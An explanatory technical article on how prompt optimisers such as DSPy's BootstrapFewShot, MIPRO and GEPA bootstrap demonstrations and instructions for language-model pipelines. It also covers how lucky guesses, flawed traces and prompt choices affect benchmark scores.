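# Automatically bootstrapped demonstrations for language-model pipelines, and what they imply for measuring what models can do

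## What are demonstrations, pipelines and prompt optimisers?

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and writes a continuation. Developers mostly write prompts by hand, by trial and error, and a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another. A prompt optimiser is a program that automates this work by searching for the prompt that makes a model score highest on a given task. Many optimisers also get the model to produce part of its own prompt. They run it on practice questions and save the runs that end in a right answer as examples for it to imitate.

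Engineers built these tools to improve products, but the tools also matter for measuring what models can do. A statement such as "this model scores 80% on that test" leaves out the prompt somebody chose, and a different prompt might have produced 70% or 85%.

### What goes into a prompt

*Demonstrate-Search-Predict* (Khattab, Santhanam and colleagues, 2022) uses the question "How many storeys are in the castle David Gregory inherited?" to show what is hard for a language model. The simplest prompt for this question is an instruction, such as "Answer the question with a short phrase", followed by the question itself.

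A developer can also put demonstrations in between. A demonstration is a worked example with both input and output, such as the question "In which city did Akeem Ellis play in 2017?" followed by the answer "Ellesmere Port". The model then continues the pattern. Its weights, the numbers set during training, don't change. Only the text in front of the question is different.

The usual names for these arrangements come from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Zero-shot prompting gives the model an instruction and no demonstrations, one-shot adds a single demonstration, and few-shot adds several. GPT-3's few-shot prompts typically had 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as would fit in the text the model could read at once. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the same model scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot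 and 71.2% few-shot.

A demonstration shows, among other things, what form the answer should take. Brown and colleagues point out that zero-shot prompting can be "unfairly hard" because it can leave this unclear. A person asked to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" would not know which columns to include either.

Demonstrations can also show reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave a model a demonstration in which Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. They then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the demonstration stated only the answer, 11, the model wrongly answered 27. When the demonstration also spelled out that 5 + 6 = 11, the model worked through the apples the same way and correctly answered 9. A chain of thought is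 reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. Wei and colleagues wrote eight demonstrations with reasoning by hand and used the same eight for nearly all their arithmetic tests.

### Pipelines, and the labels nobody has

None of this helps much with the castle question. When Khattab and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, the question directly, it made up a castle. Connecting the model to a search system did not solve the problem, because a search on the whole question found no passage that answers it. The system must first find out which castle Gregory inherited, then look up how many storeys it has.

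A pipeline can do this. It is a program that calls a language model one or more times, with ordinary code between the calls. Each kind of model call, with its own prompt, is called a module, and the castle question needs two. The query module reads the question and any passages found so far, then writes a search query. The answer module reads the question and the passages, then writes an answer. Ordinary code passes text between the modules and the search system. The query module first writes "Which castle did David Gregory inherit?", and the search system returns a passage about Kinnairdy Castle. A second round of searching finds the number of storeys, and the answer module can then answer the question.

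Each module has its own instruction and can have its own demonstrations. A demonstration for the query module has to contain a good search query, and one for the answer module has to contain good reasoning if it is to show a chain of thought. The data that developers usually have contain neither. One training example in *Demonstrate-Search-Predict* consists of the question "When was the discoverer of Palomar 4 born?" and the answer, 1889. It does not show that one should first search for the discoverer (Edwin Hubble) and then for his date of birth.

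People can supply final answers easily, but intermediate steps are much harder. Wei and colleagues note that good written reasoning takes far more effort to produce than plain pairs of questions and answers, and search queries are arguably harder still. A query is good if it makes the pipeline's particular search system return the useful passage from its particular collection of documents, so an annotator would have to try it out. If the developer later changes the search system or adds a step, annotators may have to redo much of that labelling.

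Bootstrapping gets round the problem by accepting the intermediate steps of a run if its final answer is correct. If the pipeline answers the Palomar question with 1889, the optimiser puts the queries and reasoning from that run into the prompts as demonstrations. A run's trace is the record of every module's input and output, and a bootstrapped demonstration is one taken from a successful trace.

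*DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) includes a demonstration that Llama2-13b-chat, a small model from Meta, produced for a query module. The question is what year the author of the documentary series *The Victorians – Their Story in Pictures* was born. The model's reasoning identifies the writer and presenter as Jeremy Paxman, and its query, which no human wrote or marked as correct, is "Jeremy Paxman birth year".

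A model can reach a right answer through wrong steps. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had led one of their models to correct answers on maths problems, and found all but two of them sound. Bad reasoning is probably more common behind correct answers to yes-or-no questions, because a guess is right half the time, whereas a mistake in arithmetic rarely produces the right number by chance.

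### What an optimiser needs

According to the DSPy documentation, a typical optimiser takes a program (the pipeline), a few training inputs and a metric, which is a function that scores the pipeline's final output. For the Palomar question, the metric could check whether the output matches "1889" exactly. Developers can make it stricter, for instance by also requiring that the answer appear in one of the retrieved passages, which would rule out a lucky guess from memory. The optimiser treats whatever the metric rewards as success, so a careless metric leads to poor demonstrations.

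Given these, the optimiser looks for the highest-scoring demonstrations, instructions or both. Some optimisers also fine-tune the model, which means training it further so that its weights change. DSPy's developers say a simple run costs about two dollars and takes about ten minutes, though large models or datasets can raise the cost to tens of dollars.

The developer splits the examples into three sets, which should not overlap if the result is to be trustworthy. The optimiser makes candidate prompts from the training set and compares them on the validation set. The developer then scores the best candidate on the test set, which has not been used until then. This final test is needed because the best of twenty candidates on the validation set probably won partly by luck, which won't carry over to new questions. Khattab and colleagues used 200 questions for training, 300 for development and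 about 1,300 for the final test in their experiment on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems.

The DSPy developers suggest using 20% of the non-test examples for training and 80% for validation when running prompt optimisers, which is often the reverse of the split used to train neural networks. This is probably because a prompt has room for only a few demonstrations, so a small training set is enough, while it takes many validation examples to tell which of two prompts is better when they perform almost equally well.

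### From STaR to DSPy

The idea of keeping what leads to a right answer first appeared in this form as a way to train models. In *STaR* (March 2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues started with a small model, about ten worked examples with reasoning, and a large set of questions that had answers but no reasoning. The model wrote reasoning and an answer for each question. The researchers kept only the attempts with right answers, fine-tuned the original model on them, and had the improved model write a new batch.

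This loop eventually stalls because questions the model never gets right add nothing to its training. For those questions, Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training. On a test of common-sense questions, the resulting model did nearly as well as a fine-tuned model thirty times its size.

In October 2022, *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, described a method called Auto-CoT that put a model's own reasoning into the prompt without changing the model's weights. Auto-CoT added the phrase "Let's think step by step" to a question and used the reasoning the model wrote as a demonstration. It had no labelled answers to check that reasoning against, so any mistakes stayed in the demonstration.

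To choose questions for self-written demonstrations, Auto-CoT sorts the available questions into groups by meaning, usually eight, and takes one from each, preferring short questions with short reasoning. It varies the questions because similar ones tend to provoke the same mistake, which the prompt then repeats. GPT-3 got 128 of 600 arithmetic problems wrong without demonstrations. It still failed on 46.9% of those 128 when given self-written demonstrations from questions similar to the one being asked, but on only 25.8% when the questions were chosen at random. Across ten tests, Auto-CoT did about as well as hand-written demonstrations or better.

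*Demonstrate-Search-Predict* followed in December 2022. Like STaR, it filtered by the final answer, and like Auto-CoT, it put the results in a prompt, but it did so for every module of a pipeline at once. The pipeline ran on training questions, with steps such as writing a search query or an answer. Only runs that ended correctly yielded demonstrations, one for each step, so the models first had to get through the whole pipeline unaided on some questions. Khattab and colleagues observe that even one or two such runs can serve as the first demonstrations.

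DSPy, from October 2023, is the same group's second version, which turned the technique into general software. The developer declares each module's inputs and outputs, in a form as short as "context, question -> search_query", and writes the code that connects the modules. An optimiser fills in the prompts. Khattab and colleagues also let one pipeline supply demonstrations for another, so a large, expensive model can teach a small one. After changing the pipeline, the developer can rerun the optimiser without new labels for the intermediate steps.

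The method is still current, although the models in these four papers are long out of date. The current DSPy library includes bootstrapping optimisers, and DSPy's *Tutorial* on multi-hop retrieval builds a pipeline much like the castle one, with one module that writes search queries and another that takes notes on the results.

### What does a benchmark score describe?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The score depends partly on the prompt, although people commonly read it as a property of the model. This problem was visible before optimisers existed. Wei and colleagues cite a 2021 result in which GPT-3 classified short texts as positive or negative. When only the order of the demonstrations changed, its accuracy ranged from 54.3%, little better than guessing, to 93.4%.

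Prompts are one of several such choices. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran one model on GSM8K with the same prompts and scoring, changing only the maximum length of its answers. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens (word fragments) and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. The lower limit cut off every answer, so the first figure obviously doesn't measure the model's arithmetic, but most distortions are harder to spot.

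Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the situation as a formula. (By "pipeline" they mean the whole evaluation procedure, not a program of the castle kind.) Slightly simplified, the score of model m is

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

where D is the set of questions, P turns them into prompts, I runs the model, E extracts and marks the answers, and A combines the marks into one number. The model is one ingredient among several, and a change to any of the others can move S while m stays the same. In their audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, a switch between zero-shot, four-shot and chain-of-thought prompts moved a model's score by up to 40 percentage points. The median was 7, which is a better guide to what usually happens.

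How much the choice of prompt matters depends on what one wants to know. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested more and less specific prompts on 15 models. For the median model, the overall score changed by 0.034, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. A change of that size would not make the strongest model look like the weakest, but in the crowded middle of the table even 0.01 or 0.02 could move a model by several places.

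An optimiser changes the prompt, P, and can find a different P for every model. A model's score with one particular prompt is therefore a different quantity from the highest score that any prompt could produce, which nobody can measure because nobody can try every prompt. In the DSPy paper, Khattab and colleagues propose comparing models on GSM8K with a stated program and a stated method of optimising it, rather than on GSM8K alone. Other people can repeat that measurement, but its result depends on the model, the program and the optimiser together, and most people who look up a benchmark score want to know about the model.

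## How can a program write its own demonstrations?

BootstrapFewShot is the simplest DSPy optimiser that bootstraps demonstrations. More elaborate optimisers also start by bootstrapping. DSPy's MIPROv2, for instance, collects traces from high-scoring runs before it drafts new instructions.

### One pass through the training set

The teacher is the pipeline whose runs supply the demonstrations. Unless the developer chooses another, it is a copy of the student, the pipeline that will receive them. Slightly simplified, the optimiser does this:

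```
for each example in the training set:
    stop if there are enough bootstrapped demonstrations
    repeat up to max_rounds times:
        remove this example from the teacher's own prompts
        run the teacher on the example's input, recording the trace
        if metric(example, final output, trace) passes:
            for each module call in the trace:
                save its input and output as a demonstration
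                    for that module
            go on to the next example
fill the remaining places with plain labelled examples
```

A successful run on the Palomar question yields one demonstration for each search query and one for the final reasoning and answer. Each query demonstration includes the question and passages that the query module received. If the answer gives the wrong year, the optimiser discards the whole trace, including any good queries.

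Khattab and colleagues print a demonstration that Llama2-13b-chat produced this way for GSM8K. In the problem, Mark bakes bread that has to rise for 120 minutes twice, and he spends another 10 minutes kneading and 30 baking. The optimiser had only the question and its answer, 280. The model wrote the reasoning: 240 minutes of rising, then 240 + 10 + 30 = 280.

In the 2023 version of DSPy, the teacher started with no demonstrations. In the current version, according to DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family*, a guide to this group of optimisers, the optimiser puts up to 16 plain labelled examples into the teacher's prompts before the first run. These could include the question the teacher is about to answer, along with its answer, so the optimiser removes the current example before each run to prevent the teacher from copying it.

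By default, DSPy allows at most 4 bootstrapped demonstrations and 16 labelled ones, and runs one round, or one attempt per training example. The limit of 16 covers both kinds. Bootstrapped demonstrations take the first 4 places in each module's prompt, followed by up to 12 plain labelled examples, which contain no reasoning or search queries. The guide calls the plain examples "ballast against bootstrap overfitting", presumably because they stop the prompt from depending entirely on four runs that happened to work.

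When set to run more than one round, the optimiser retries a failed example and moves on once an attempt succeeds. Later rounds run at temperature 1.0. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of each word is, and at a low temperature a second attempt would often repeat the first. DSPy's developers advise against more than two or three rounds unless the metric is very strict, because every round adds to the cost.

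### How many examples does it take?

If the teacher passes the metric on a fraction p of the training examples, collecting k demonstrations takes k/p examples on average. At a pass rate of 40%, four demonstrations take an average of 4/0.4 = 10 examples. The castle pipeline calls the model three times per run, so this requires only about 30 calls. However, ten examples have a 38% chance of yielding fewer than four demonstrations.

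The number of examples needed rises quickly as the pass rate falls. To collect four demonstrations, the optimiser needs 80 examples on average at a pass rate of 5%, and 400 at 1%. A developer with 200 examples and a pass rate of 1% can expect two demonstrations, with a 13% chance of none. At a pass rate of zero, the method produces no demonstrations, however many examples there are.

Pipelines make this worse, because every step has to work in the same run. If three steps each succeed 70% of the time and the pipeline can't recover from a mistake, only 34% of runs pass. But splitting a hard task into steps can make each step much easier. Khattab and colleagues found that a well-divided pipeline usually succeeds on at least a few training examples, even with an unreliable model.

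A few failed attempts don't show that a model can't solve a question. *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) tested four open-weight models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, on mathematics and general knowledge. It looked at the questions that a model got wrong in all six randomly sampled attempts. The models solved between 10% and 29% of these in six attempts without random sampling, using the same amount of computation. So a developer whose optimiser finds no demonstrations might try a different way of generating answers before concluding that the model can't do the task.

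### Stronger teachers and repeated bootstrapping

The standard remedy for a low pass rate is a stronger teacher, such as the same pipeline running on a more capable model. If the student passes 5% of the time and the teacher 80%, the average number of examples needed for four demonstrations falls from 80 to 5. The teacher can also be a different and more expensive pipeline, as long as its modules match the student's, so that the optimiser can assign each demonstration to the right module. This leaves open whether a score obtained with such help still measures the student's own ability.

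A developer without a stronger model can bootstrap twice. The first pass gives the pipeline a few demonstrations, probably from easy questions. The improved pipeline then becomes the teacher for a fresh copy of the original. Because its pass rate is higher, it can supply demonstrations from questions the original could not answer.

Khattab and colleagues tried this on GSM8K with the simplest possible program, a single call that takes a question and returns an answer. On their 300 development questions, Llama2-13b-chat scored 7.0% with no demonstrations, 28.0% after one pass and 37.3% after two. In each pass the optimiser tried several sets of demonstrations and kept the one that did best on those same 300 questions, so the later figures are slightly inflated. Scores on the test set were similar, at 9.4% with no demonstrations and 36.5% after two passes. At a pass rate of about 7%, the 200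 training questions would yield about 14 successes, which was evidently enough to start the bootstrapping.

The score probably rose because the bootstrapped demonstrations led the model to write out its working on every question, although the program did not ask for any reasoning. The metric checked only the last number in the answer, so answers that included working could still pass, and the bootstrapped prompts contained answers of this kind. Runs that included working were probably right more often, so more of them got through the filter and became demonstrations. Plain labelled examples, which show only a question and a number, had lowered the same model's score from 7.0% to 4.3%.

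The second pass can raise accuracy more than the first. Khattab and colleagues also tested an agent that alternates between reasoning and searching. They used HotPotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. With Llama2-13b-chat, the agent answered 20.0% of the development questions exactly right without demonstrations, 24.7% after one pass and 40.0% after two. With demonstrations adapted from expert-written ones, it scored 28.3%.

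Giving a teacher too much help can make its demonstrations worse. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search Wikipedia and answer questions. In one experiment they took 1,456 questions that the model had failed, told it where it had gone wrong, and let it try again from that point. When they added successful new attempts to the training data, the model's average score fell from 34.5% to 23.8%. Its reasoning in the new attempts was full of remarks about the feedback, which it would not receive in normal use. This was fine-tuning, so a few such demonstrations in a prompt might do less damage, but a filter that checks only the final answer would still accept runs that are right for reasons the student can't reproduce.

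### The tilt towards easy questions

BootstrapFewShot takes the first few successes it finds, and most of these come from questions the model already tends to get right. Suppose half the training questions are easy, with a pass rate of 75%, and half are hard, with a pass rate of 5%. The overall rate is 40%, as before, but only one accepted trace in 16 comes from a hard question. The chance that all four demonstrations come from easy questions is 77%.

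Such demonstrations are still useful for showing the form of an answer or the habit of writing out reasoning. They are less likely to show how to deal with what makes the hard questions difficult, and most of the room for raising the score is in those questions.

More attempts per question reduce the tilt toward easy questions. With up to five rounds, nearly every easy question and 23% of the hard ones pass at some point, which raises the hard questions' share of accepted traces from 6% to 18%. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method for building mathematics training data in which the model tries each problem twice, then makes 10 attempts at those with no correct answer yet, then 100 at those still left. This makes sense for mathematics, but on a multiple-choice test the same schedule would accept many lucky guesses.

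### Right answers by luck

Suppose a model can solve 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest. The guesses are right a quarter of the time, so they add 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 to the pass rate, bringing it to 55%. Lucky guesses therefore make up 0.15/0.55 = 27% of the accepted traces, and each of these pairs a right answer with reasoning that did not lead to it. If the optimiser takes four traces, there is a 72% chance that at least one is a lucky guess.

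In general, if the model solves a share s of the questions and a guess is right with probability g, the lucky share of accepted traces is

L = (1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g)

For yes-or-no questions, g is 0.5 and the same model's lucky share is 43%. If the answer is a number the model would guess correctly one time in a hundred, the lucky share is 1.5%.

Extra rounds make the problem worse, because the model retries only the questions it has just failed. With up to five rounds, the chance that at least one guess is right is 1 − 0.75⁵ = 76%. Lucky guesses then account for 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.46 of all questions, against 0.40 that the model really solved, so they make up about 53% of the accepted traces. With unlimited rounds the figure would approach 60%, since every question would eventually pass. Real models don't follow this pattern exactly, since a model may rule out two options or repeat the same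 wrong answer every time. But more attempts clearly bring in more lucky guesses along with the harder questions, which conflicts with the previous remedy.

Requiring repeated success has the opposite effect. If the developer accepts a trace only when the model answers correctly in two independent runs, a guess passes one time in 16, and the share of accepted traces that are lucky guesses falls from 27% to 9%. The second run roughly doubles the cost, and the stricter rule will exclude some questions that the model solves only occasionally.

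An unreliable metric can let bad traces through, just as a guess can. Many tasks have no exact answer to match, so the developer asks another language model to judge the output. Suppose this judge accepts every good output and one in ten bad outputs. If 40% of the outputs are good, 13% of the accepted traces are bad. If only 5% are good, 66% of the accepted traces are bad. An accurate metric therefore matters most when the model is weak, which is also when developers are most tempted to loosen the metric to get any demonstrations at all.

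A model can reach a right answer through wrong steps even without luck. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured how often correct answers come with invalid reasoning, using artificial word problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. They trained a small model, about the size of GPT-2, only on valid solutions to problems of up to 15 operations. The share of its correct answers that came with invalid reasoning rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23.

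In the last group, just over half of the invalid traces had correct arithmetic. The usual fault was a step that used the wrong quantity. In one problem, about manatees, two different quantities both equal 21, so a solution that adds the wrong one still gets the right total, and a reader who checks only the sums would not notice. The models were tiny and the problems synthetic, so the percentages don't transfer to current systems. The trend probably matters for bootstrapping, though, because the most valuable traces, those from questions at the edge of a model's ability, are also the least trustworthy.

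### Wrong steps inside a pipeline

In a pipeline, each module's output becomes a separate demonstration, so a bad search query can serve as an example for all later queries. The DSPy paper seems to contain a mild case. The question is when the first novel in the series behind *The Twilight Saga: The Official Illustrated Guide* came out, and the bootstrapped query is "When was the first of the vampire-themed fantasy romance novels published?" The query doesn't mention Twilight, and one of the passages given to the module described another such series, *The Dark Heroine*. The pipeline still passed the metric, perhaps because the model could already give the year without the search results.

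*DSPy Assertions* (Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem. BootstrapFewShot sometimes accepted runs with a correct final answer but incorrect intermediate outputs, which became bad demonstrations for the intermediate modules. The solution was to let developers attach checks to intermediate steps. In a pipeline that answers HotPotQA questions, two checks required each search query to be shorter than 100 characters and different from the queries before it.

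When a check fails, the pipeline reruns the module with the rejected output and an error message added to the prompt. DSPy's documentation shows this for a question about an actress who played Ophelia and appeared in the film *The Shore*. The first query strings together two long descriptions and exceeds the length limit. After the error message, the model shortens it to "actress Ophelia RSC Hamlet" + "actress The Shore". Only the teacher needs the checks during bootstrapping. The student learns from the tidier demonstrations and can run without the checks.

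GPT-3.5 answered 41.6% of 500 test questions correctly with no demonstrations and 40.4% with ordinary bootstrapped ones, so ordinary bootstrapping did not help here. With the checks in place during bootstrapping, it answered 46.2% correctly. That is 29 more questions than with ordinary bootstrapping, a moderate gain for a test of this size. For writing engaging and accurate tweets, a combined quality score rose from 32.8 to 42.9. For writing quiz questions, it fell slightly, from 81.7 to 80.5.

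These results don't isolate the effect of filtering, because Singhvi and colleagues also put some failed attempts into the prompts, with corrections, so that the student could learn what to avoid. Some of the improvement may come from those examples. The checks are also quite shallow, since a short and original query can still be a search for the wrong thing. The Twilight query, for example, would pass the length check.

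Kim and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, though again for fine-tuning. They selected training examples for their search model in two ways, once by the final answer alone and once with a second model that also judged every step. Flawed but successful runs made up 19.8% of the preferred examples when selected by final answer alone, and 10.7% with the step checks. After training on the answer-only selection, 40.3% of the search model's correct answers came after at least one flawed step, compared with 26.8% after training on the step-checked selection.

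Those percentages depend on labels that another language model gave the steps. When Kim and colleagues had a stronger model repeat some of the labelling, the two sets of labels matched on 91% of final answers but only 77% of search steps. The exact rates are therefore uncertain. The gap between the two models being compared is more reliable, because the same labeller assessed both without being told which was which.

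DSPy's developers have since dropped Assertions. DSPy's *Output Refinement* lists BestOfN and Refine as the replacements as of version 2.6. BestOfN runs a module up to a set number of times and scores each output with a function the developer supplies. A simpler option is to write a metric that rejects a run with a bad query even if its answer is right, which is possible because BootstrapFewShot passes the whole trace to the metric. This lowers the pass rate. If 40% of runs end correctly and three quarters of those also pass the intermediate check, the rate is 30%, and four demonstrations take about 13 examples instead of 10.

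### How much harm does a flawed demonstration do?

Demonstrations may not need to be as accurate as one would expect. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) tested agents whose prompts included records of earlier attempts, on simulated science tasks and on programming problems. The agents did about as well when the content of those records was scrambled as when it was intact, but much worse when random permissible actions replaced the real attempts. It seems that the records had to be genuine attempts at the right task, but did not have to be correct.

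Similarly, the step checks in *PRO-Step* roughly halved the share of flawed runs among the preferred training examples, but the average score rose only from 32.7% to 34.5%. Many flawed steps are probably harmless, such as a useless search that the model follows with a better one. Others are very minor. In one demonstration that Khattab and colleagues print, the model calculates a 10% discount on $130 and writes that the customers "will pay 10% of $130 = $13", before correctly charging them $117. A model that imitates this demonstration will learn the method but probably not the mistake.

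Still, some flawed demonstrations do mislead. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) describes an agent that saves every successful attempt in a database and looks up the most relevant ones at each step of a new task. This raised its success rate from 73% to 89% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world. But some of the saved attempts had succeeded despite bad decisions, and the agent failed when it used them as examples.

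Because each success helps produce the next, a bad example collected early can influence many later ones. Sarukkai and colleagues ran the same procedure five times on a database-query task and got noticeably different results, which they attribute partly to small differences in the first examples collected. Repeated bootstrapping in DSPy carries the same risk, since the second pass learns from whatever examples the first pass accepted.

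Their answer was to judge each saved attempt by what happens when the agent uses it. The score is

Q = Σ oᵢfᵢ / Σ fᵢ

where the sums run over the tasks in which the agent looked up that attempt, fᵢ is how often it did so during task i, and oᵢ is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. An attempt that the agent consulted three times in a successful task and once in a failed one scores 0.75. This is a rough measure, because an attempt that comes up mainly in easy tasks will score well whether or not it helps. It does, however, test something that the final-answer filter ignores, namely whether the demonstration is any use to the next run. With this score, and a second method that periodically replaced the worst database with a copy of the best, the success rate on ALFWorld reached 93%.

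## How does an optimiser choose among demonstrations and instructions?

A demonstration that is useful on its own may add little if the prompt already has three similar ones, and its value can also depend on the instruction and on the other modules' prompts. An optimiser therefore has to choose demonstrations and instructions together.

### The objective and the size of the search

The formal statement of the problem here follows Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*. Call every place in a pipeline's prompts where the text can vary a slot. If each module has one instruction and three demonstrations, the two-module castle pipeline has eight slots. Let S be a choice of text for all the slots, and let Φ_S be the pipeline with that text filled in. The optimiser looks for

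S* = argmax_S (1/n) Σ μ(Φ_S(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is the input of example i, yᵢ is its label, n is the number of labelled examples and μ is the metric. In words, S* is the text that gives the pipeline its highest average score on those examples.

No program can solve this exactly, because a slot can hold any text. Model training has a similar objective, but it can calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the error. An optimiser that only sends text to a model and gets text back can't make that calculation, so it can only try a prompt and look at the score.

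Suppose the optimiser picks three demonstrations for one module from a pool of 50. Ignoring their order, there are (50 × 49 × 48)/6 = 19,600 possible sets. With two modules, each with its own pool of 50, there are 19,600² combinations, or about 384 million. Even with the instructions fixed, scoring all of them on 100 examples would take about 38 billion program runs, so an optimiser may try only 16 combinations.

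### Random search

The simplest way to pick those 16 is at random. DSPy's BootstrapFewShotWithRandomSearch runs BootstrapFewShot many times, shuffling the training examples before each run. BootstrapFewShot takes the first successes it finds, so a different order gives different demonstrations. The optimiser also varies how many demonstrations it collects. It then scores every candidate on the validation set and returns the one with the highest average score.

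DSPy also includes three other candidates: the pipeline without demonstrations, the pipeline with only labelled examples, and a BootstrapFewShot run on the unshuffled training set. If bootstrapped demonstrations hurt performance, one of the first two should score highest.

Random search can find a good combination by trying only 16 of the 384 million, because it doesn't need to find the best one. The chance that at least one of 16 random candidates is in the top tenth of all combinations is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%, however many combinations there are. For the top hundredth, the chance is only 15%. Random search therefore works well only when good combinations are common.

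The optimiser also has to identify good candidates. Suppose one candidate would get 55% of all possible questions right and another 50%. If their scores vary independently, the better candidate scores higher on 100 validation questions only about three times in four.

If the developer doesn't supply a separate validation set, DSPy uses the training set for validation. This is risky because a prompt with 16 demonstrations drawn from 100 training examples can contain the answers to 16 of the questions used to compare it with other prompts.

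Each of these candidates uses the same demonstrations for every question. KNNFewShot, another DSPy optimiser, instead finds the training examples most similar to each new question and bootstraps demonstrations from them. This helps when no single set suits all the questions, but it requires a small optimisation run for every answer.

### Which module deserves the credit?

Random search doesn't use the scores of earlier candidates to choose the next one. To do better, an optimiser has to work out which parts of a prompt helped. This is hard in a pipeline because the metric scores only the final output. If the castle pipeline gives the wrong number of storeys, the query module may have written a bad search query, or the answer module may have taken the wrong number from a good passage. The score is zero either way. Working out how much each module contributed to the result is called credit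 assignment.

An optimiser can change one module at a time and keep each change that raises the score, but this can miss changes that only help together. Suppose the pipeline answers 40% of questions correctly. A new query instruction finds better passages, but the answer module mostly ignores them and answers from memory, so the score stays at 40%. A new answer instruction that tells the model to rely on the passages doesn't help either while the old queries still find poor ones. With both changes the score might rise to 60%, but an optimiser that tested them separately would reject both. In preliminary experiments, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found this one-at-a-time method much slower than the alternatives and no more effective.

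Another approach is to show a language model the instructions tried so far, with their scores, and ask for a better one. OPRO does this for single prompts. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues adapted it to pipelines by keeping a separate history for each module and recording the whole pipeline's score next to each instruction. A bad query instruction can then get a high score because it ran alongside a good answer instruction.

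### MIPRO

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues' main method, MIPRO, uses a statistical model for credit assignment. The current version in DSPy, MIPROv2, works in three steps.

The optimiser first bootstraps several sets of demonstrations for each module. A language model then writes several candidate instructions for each module. According to DSPy, this model receives a summary of the training data, a summary of the pipeline's code, some bootstrapped demonstrations and a randomly chosen tip such as "be creative" or "be concise". The tips are meant to vary the instructions.

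The background information doesn't always help. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues used OPRO to write instructions with and without the summaries. On HoVer, where the pipeline searches Wikipedia for articles relevant to a claim, the summaries raised the test score from 25.7% to 32.5%. On ScoNe, a set of logic puzzles with nested negations, they lowered the score from 76.1% to 73.5%.

In the third step, MIPRO searches combinations of demonstration sets and instructions. With ten sets and ten instructions for each of two modules, there are 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations. This is far fewer than 384 million because MIPRO chooses whole sets of demonstrations rather than individual ones.

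MIPRO chooses which combinations to try with the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, a standard method for tuning machine-learning settings. The estimator divides past trials into a high-scoring group and the rest, then compares how often each option appears in the two groups. Suppose the best five of 20 trials count as high-scoring. If one set of demonstrations appears in three of those five (60%) and in three of the other 15 (20%), it is three times as common among the high-scoring trials, so the estimator will tend to pick it again. Options it has barely tried keep some chance of selection. MIPRO's version also models options jointly, so it can capture cases where a certain query instruction works well only with a certain answer instruction.

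To save money, MIPROv2 scores each combination on only 35 validation examples by default. With so few examples, a candidate that truly scores 55% beats one that truly scores 50% only about two times in three. But the estimator pools results across trials. In 40 random trials, each of the ten query instructions would appear about four times, giving roughly 140 scored examples per instruction, although the other choices also affect those scores. After every five trials, MIPROv2 takes the combination with the best average so far and scores it on the whole validation set. At the end, it returns the best of the fully evaluated combinations.

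The main weakness of this design is that MIPRO writes all its instructions before the search begins. If all ten instructions for a module omit an important rule, the estimator can only choose the best of those ten.

### GEPA

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe an optimiser that keeps writing new instructions as it learns what goes wrong. The name stands for Genetic-Pareto. "Genetic" refers to the way new candidates descend from old ones, and "Pareto" to the rule for choosing which candidates to develop further. Slightly simplified, the method is:

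```
score the original pipeline on the validation set
    and put it in the pool
until the budget runs out:
    pick a candidate from the pool
    pick one of its modules, taking each in turn
    run the candidate on a few training examples
    show a model the module's instruction, the traces,
        the scores and any written feedback,
        and ask it for a better instruction
    run the changed candidate on the same examples
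    if its average score has risen:
        add it to the pool
        score it on the whole validation set
return the candidate with the best average validation score
```

For a pipeline that answers HotPotQA questions, the original instruction for the second search was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." After optimisation with GPT-4.1 Mini, the instruction filled most of a page. It included an explanation that the first search usually finds documents about only one of the subjects in the question, and that the second query should look for what is missing instead of rephrasing the question. It also contained an example in which the summary has the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, with the suggested query "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". The example probably comes from a training question, so the instruction contains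 something close to a demonstration.

GEPA handles credit assignment mainly by having a model read the traces. If a trace shows that the query module searched for the wrong castle, a capable model can often tell, as a person would, that this is the module to fix. The metric can help by returning written feedback along with the score, such as a compiler error or a list of documents the search missed. It can also return feedback on a single module's output. According to DSPy's *GEPA in depth*, if the metric returns only a number, the model that rewrites the instruction gets little more than "This trajectory got a score of" followed by that number, and GEPA becomes much weaker.

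GEPA chooses which candidate to develop next by looking at which candidates do best on each validation example. If it always chose the one with the best average score, the search could get stuck improving one approach. Suppose there are four questions. Candidate A answers questions 1, 2 and 3 correctly, B answers 1 and 4, and C answers 1 and 2. GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every question and better on one. It then picks between A and B at random, in proportion to the number of questions on which each has the top score. A has three and B has two, so A has a 60% chance and B 40%. Always picking A would lose whatever in B's instructions helps with question 4.

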